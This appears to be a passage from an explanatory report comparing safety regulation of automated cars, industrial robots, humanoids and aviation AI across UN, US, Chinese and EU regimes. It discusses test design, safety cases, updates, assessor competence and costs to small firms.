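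The comparison with a careful driver is therefore important, and manufacturers can make it in different ways. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks them to explain how they apply the concept and doesn't presume that any approach is better than another. Waymo compares crash rates, but its benchmark includes drunk and careless drivers, so a lower crash rate than the benchmark doesn't show that a car matches a careful driver.

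Another kind of evidence compares the system's reactions with a human driver's, but this can overlook the value of anticipating danger. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car moving at 10 metres per second. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² hits the child at about 5.5 metres per second, whereas a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard stops after about 10 metres. But a careful driver who saw parked cars outside a school might already have slowed to 7 metres per second, and would then stop in 10.5 metres despite the slower reaction. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, raised this problem in comments on draft rules for automated vehicles. It welcomed the requirement that cars anticipate danger but objected that the draft did not explicitly assess whether they do.

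### Two treaties and a guidance document

The Forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties with different effects. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. These countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. A car approved in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Its version of the requirements, a Global Technical Regulation, binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

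UN Regulation 185, the version for type-approval countries, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so.

Manufacturers may have to prepare their first applications without final guidance. The drafting groups have been writing guidance that explains the requirements with examples and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date, about two months after the regulation should take effect. Some countries wanted to adopt the guidance sooner, but others feared a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. Because the rules are so general, the guidance will probably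 determine much of what counts as enough evidence.

### Driving tests in the United States and China

The United States voted for the global rules but will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations, according to Sidley. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires the standards they certify against to be specific and objective. A company can't measure whether a risk is "unreasonable" the way it can measure whether a headlamp is bright enough. Under the 1998 agreement, the United States should still consider the text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that finds it can't adopt a global regulation gives the Forum its reasons in writing.

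NHTSA is planning tests of "behavioral competencies", which might include stopping for a school bus or giving way to an ambulance. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency scheduled its first request for comments on the tests for October 2026, and intends to find measurements that predict safety outcomes for each competency. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a national strategy, published in September, that promises the first federal standards of this kind.

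No federal standard yet covers how well an automated car drives. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, which work only after something has gone wrong. In 2026 it asked to extend its crash-reporting requirement for three years and narrow it to focus on safety-critical information.

China's draft mandatory national standard combines the two approaches. It includes the core of the global rules and adds uniform test scenarios, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布* (刘, 2026). Officials had finished drafting it by June 2026 and were waiting for final approval. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) adds that the standard will set more detailed requirements for cars that sometimes need a driver and for those that don't, and will require manufacturers to train users to prevent misuse.

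Objective tests are harder to write for driving than for headlamps. A rule that a car must never cross a solid line is easy to check automatically, but a good driver will cross one to avoid a cyclist who has fallen. Test designers have to list such exceptions in advance or let a person judge the result, which brings back some subjectivity. Developers can also tune a car to pass known scenarios, unless the testers vary the details.

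### Machines that keep learning under European law

Robots other than vehicles fall mostly under general machinery law. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers can continue to assess their own products under it. But if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping a robot arm, an independent body must examine it, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard.

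The regulation requires the control system of such a machine to keep it within its defined task and movement space. A warehouse robot that taught itself a shortcut outside its marked area would break this rule, but one that learned to pass close behind people within the area might not. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment any changes in behaviour that it can foresee when it sells the machine. The machine must keep data about its safety-related decisions for a year and a log of new safety software versions for five years.

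The regulation requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". Of the rules discussed here, this one most directly addresses whether people can foresee a robot's next action. But the regulation sets no test for it, and the experiments on legible motion suggest a movement that seems clear to the designer may not be clear to a care worker.

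The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that learns in the factory every night, but it's less clear whether it covers one that the maker trained before sale and then froze, as most makers do. An assessor who reads the term narrowly would let makers assess the most common kind of learned component themselves.

Manufacturers can also avoid the independent examination through design. If a laser scanner and a conventional braking routine protect people, the learned policy that moves the boxes performs no safety function, whatever its size. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put a simple, checkable layer around the policy, although such a layer can't stop a robot from handing a resident the wrong medicine.

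The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems to learned safety components in machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone these requirements to August 2028 at the latest. The package has since become law, according to a headline carried by ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), so manufacturers can no longer rely on the original text.

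### Factory arms and humanoids

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for factory robot arms. It covers both the robot and the workplace around it, and relies on properties that engineers can measure, such as speed, stopping distance and contact force. Where a robot may touch people, the standard sets a force limit for each part of the body. The limit for a hand trapped against a surface is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

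The standard also sets reliability levels for the circuits and software that perform safety functions. Performance level d, a common one, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers calculate this from the failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and from how well the system detects its own faults. The method suits parts that wear out or break, but a learned detector trained without examples of crouching people can miss them every time without any component failing. ISO 10218 works for an arm controlled by a learned policy mainly because conventional safety functions can enforce the standard's limits whatever the policy does.

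That approach suits humanoids less well, since cutting the power can make them fall. A separate ISO standard for industrial robots that stay upright by active control, ISO 25785-1, was still in development in 2026.

China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. One covers simulation platforms. The standards also include minimum scores, such as 90% success in grasping rigid objects, so a buyer can compare two robots against the same number, which a safety case rarely allows.

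How much a passed test proves depends on the number of trials. A robot whose true success rate is 85% has about a 40% chance of scoring 90% or better in 20 trials. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 90%, a robot needs 29 successes in a row, or more trials if any fail. A grasping score also measures capability more than safety. A robot that drops one mug in ten meets a 90% minimum whether those mugs are empty or full of hot tea.

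### Aviation's unfinished standard

Conventional aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C, which requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. For the most critical software, developers must meet 71 objectives. They trace each requirement to the code, and their tests must show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome by itself. These tests don't serve their purpose for a neural network, because its code contains hardly any decisions. A handful of images might exercise all of the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

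Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, are drafting a joint supplement for learned components, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It extends the chain of evidence to the training data, so engineers can trace a requirement to the examples that represent it and to tests on separate data. The first edition covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. After repeated delays, the two bodies now aim to publish it by 31 December 2026.

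The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is working on rules in parallel, and in November 2025 it proposed its first general requirements for trustworthy AI. These concentrate on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Further rulemaking would apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation. A regulation usually states what a company must achieve, and an industry standard describes a way to achieve it that the authority accepts. Until both are final, a company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence to provide.

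The delay has drawbacks, but it also reflects how strict aviation's requirements are. Testing alone can't show that a camera-driven network meets the industry's target for catastrophic failures. Companies can still use networks for less critical functions, or pair them with a verified recovery system, as ASTM F3269 describes.

### Fixed numbers and written arguments

The regimes differ in what they would let someone predict about a robot.

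| Rules | Main evidence | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | Safety case, audits, tests and reports from use | Whether the car's overall risk is acceptable, and where it can drive |
| Planned US driving standards | Repeatable tests of driving skills | How the car behaves in the tested situations |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, with independent examination of learned safety functions | The machine's limits and, through its signals, its next action |
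| ISO 10218 | Measured forces, speeds and stopping distances | The arm's limits |
| Chinese humanoid standards | Minimum scores on set tasks | Success rates on those tasks |
| Draft aviation standard | Traceable data, development records and separate tests | Failure rates and limits |

A numerical threshold makes the regulator's decision predictable, but not necessarily the robot's behavior. The certainty Morrison promises is that a company will know whether it has passed. A car could pass every test and still drive into a flooded road if no test covered floods. A safety case can cover floods if someone thinks of them, but assessors might disagree about whether the argument is good enough, which makes approval less certain for the company.

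Waymo's school-bus fault shows what each approach can miss. The cars would probably have passed a test of stopping for school buses before the August 2025 release introduced the fault. The test would have caught the fault only if Waymo had repeated it on that release, with a bus in the kind of position the software mishandled. Under the UN rules, an assessor would have examined how the company checks its releases, and Waymo would have had to report the first violations. But a good process can still miss a fault, and Waymo could report a violation only after a car had passed a bus.

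Combining fixed tests with a written safety argument makes more sense than choosing between them. Fixed tests suit well-known dangers, such as pedestrians and school buses, and the written argument has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. European Commission rules for automated cars already combine performance tests with the manufacturer's own safety documentation, because the systems are too complex for tests alone. China is adding test scenarios to the global rules for much the same purpose.

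### Independent checks and software updates

An independent assessor has less reason than the manufacturer to overlook a weakness, but usually sees only what the manufacturer provides. The UN rules let authorities run their own confirmatory tests. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) sets out what should happen if a car appears to fail one. The assessor sends the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the test. If its results match the assessor's, the manufacturer develops a remedy; otherwise, the two sides discuss the difference and agree on the next step. This protects manufacturers from faulty tests, but a failure that occurs once in 20 runs could easily not recur, so both sides would need to agree on enough runs beforehand.

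Self-certification is faster and leaves responsibility clearly with the company, but the public may discover faults before the regulator does, as happened with the school buses. It works best when the regulator can obtain good data and order a recall quickly.

Updates complicate type approval because the authority approves a particular version. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to return to the authority if it does. Almost any retraining of a learned driving system could have such an effect. Under self-certification, the company doesn't need approval, so it can release an update immediately, but it is responsible if the update goes wrong.

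Machinery law leaves more room for planned changes. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way that its manufacturer did not foresee, and so creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, can become the legal manufacturer and have to complete a new assessment. A change that the original manufacturer planned for doesn't have this effect. Aviation is stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn in service, and the draft joint standard covers only systems that have finished learning.

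### Do the rules come too late?

Critics complain that regulation can't keep up with the technology, and the lack of a standard for balancing robots supports them. So does automated driving. Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, so thousands of cars were carrying passengers before the Forum voted on the UN rules. Yet in The Star's *UN* (2024), Francois Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted them, had said that settling the rules before the vehicles arrived in large numbers followed the precedent of electric cars.

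A general rule can stay useful when the technology changes. A requirement to argue that risk is acceptable applies to both a hybrid design and an end-to-end network, while a test written for one kind of sensor may soon be irrelevant. But a general rule leaves details unsettled. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures asked the working party to count animals as road users. The experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours, some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and they left the question for a later meeting. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) quotes Stefano Ammirati, of the international motoring federation, who regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

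Waiting to write a standard can also be reasonable. A humanoid standard written in 2023 would have been based on little experience, and might have required an emergency stop that could make the robot fall on someone. The stronger complaint is that companies are selling robots in the meantime, while buyers have no agreed standard for what to ask for.

### The burden on small firms

Assessment costs much the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose an independent examination costs €200,000. To recover that, a firm that sells 20 robots has to add €10,000 to the price of each, while one that sells 10,000 adds €20. Audits, monitoring and record-keeping add costs that a large carmaker already bears for its other products. If the rules drive out small firms, buyers may have fewer designs to choose from, and the remaining designs may not be safer.

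Common rules can also save developers money. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, argues that fragmented national approaches had caused developers confusion and extra work. Small firms gain most from common rules because they can't afford a separate approval in every country. The saving applies only in countries that belong to the 1958 agreement, so a company that also wants to sell in China and the United States still has to deal with three approval systems.

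The Machinery Regulation also reduces the burden by limiting the independent examination to a machine's built-in learned safety system, rather than the whole machine. A small firm could also buy a person detector that its supplier has already had examined, though the firm would still need to show that the detector works on its own robot. Requiring less evidence from small firms would be a poor way to help them, because a scald from a small firm's robot is as harmful as one from a large firm's.

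### Whether assessors can judge the evidence

An authority that has approved brakes and headlamps for decades may have nobody who can judge whether a simulator is credible or a set of training data is complete. This problem is most serious when approval rests on a written argument, because a weak assessor can still read a force gauge but may not notice what is missing from a long argument. GlobalAutoRegs lists the qualifications of authorities and their technical services among the unresolved issues in recent discussions of whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules.

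Mutual recognition makes the problem worse. A carmaker can choose which country to apply to, and the others then accept the approval. GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked whether the new regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that only receive approvals, and the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to those that grant them. Every country therefore depends on the least capable authority that grants approvals. ETSC says an audit isn't enough to establish that a car follows another country's traffic rules, and wants authorities to check this on that country's roads.

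Authorities can hire specialists, share them with each other and run their own tests. Even an assessor who knows little about neural networks can see that a safety argument is wrong if the car fails a simple physical test. But specialists are scarce, and many work for the companies under assessment. In aviation, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, official reviews criticised how the American regulator had overseen assessment work that it delegated to Boeing. Unlike a neural network, the software in that case was conventional, and an expert could read it line by line.
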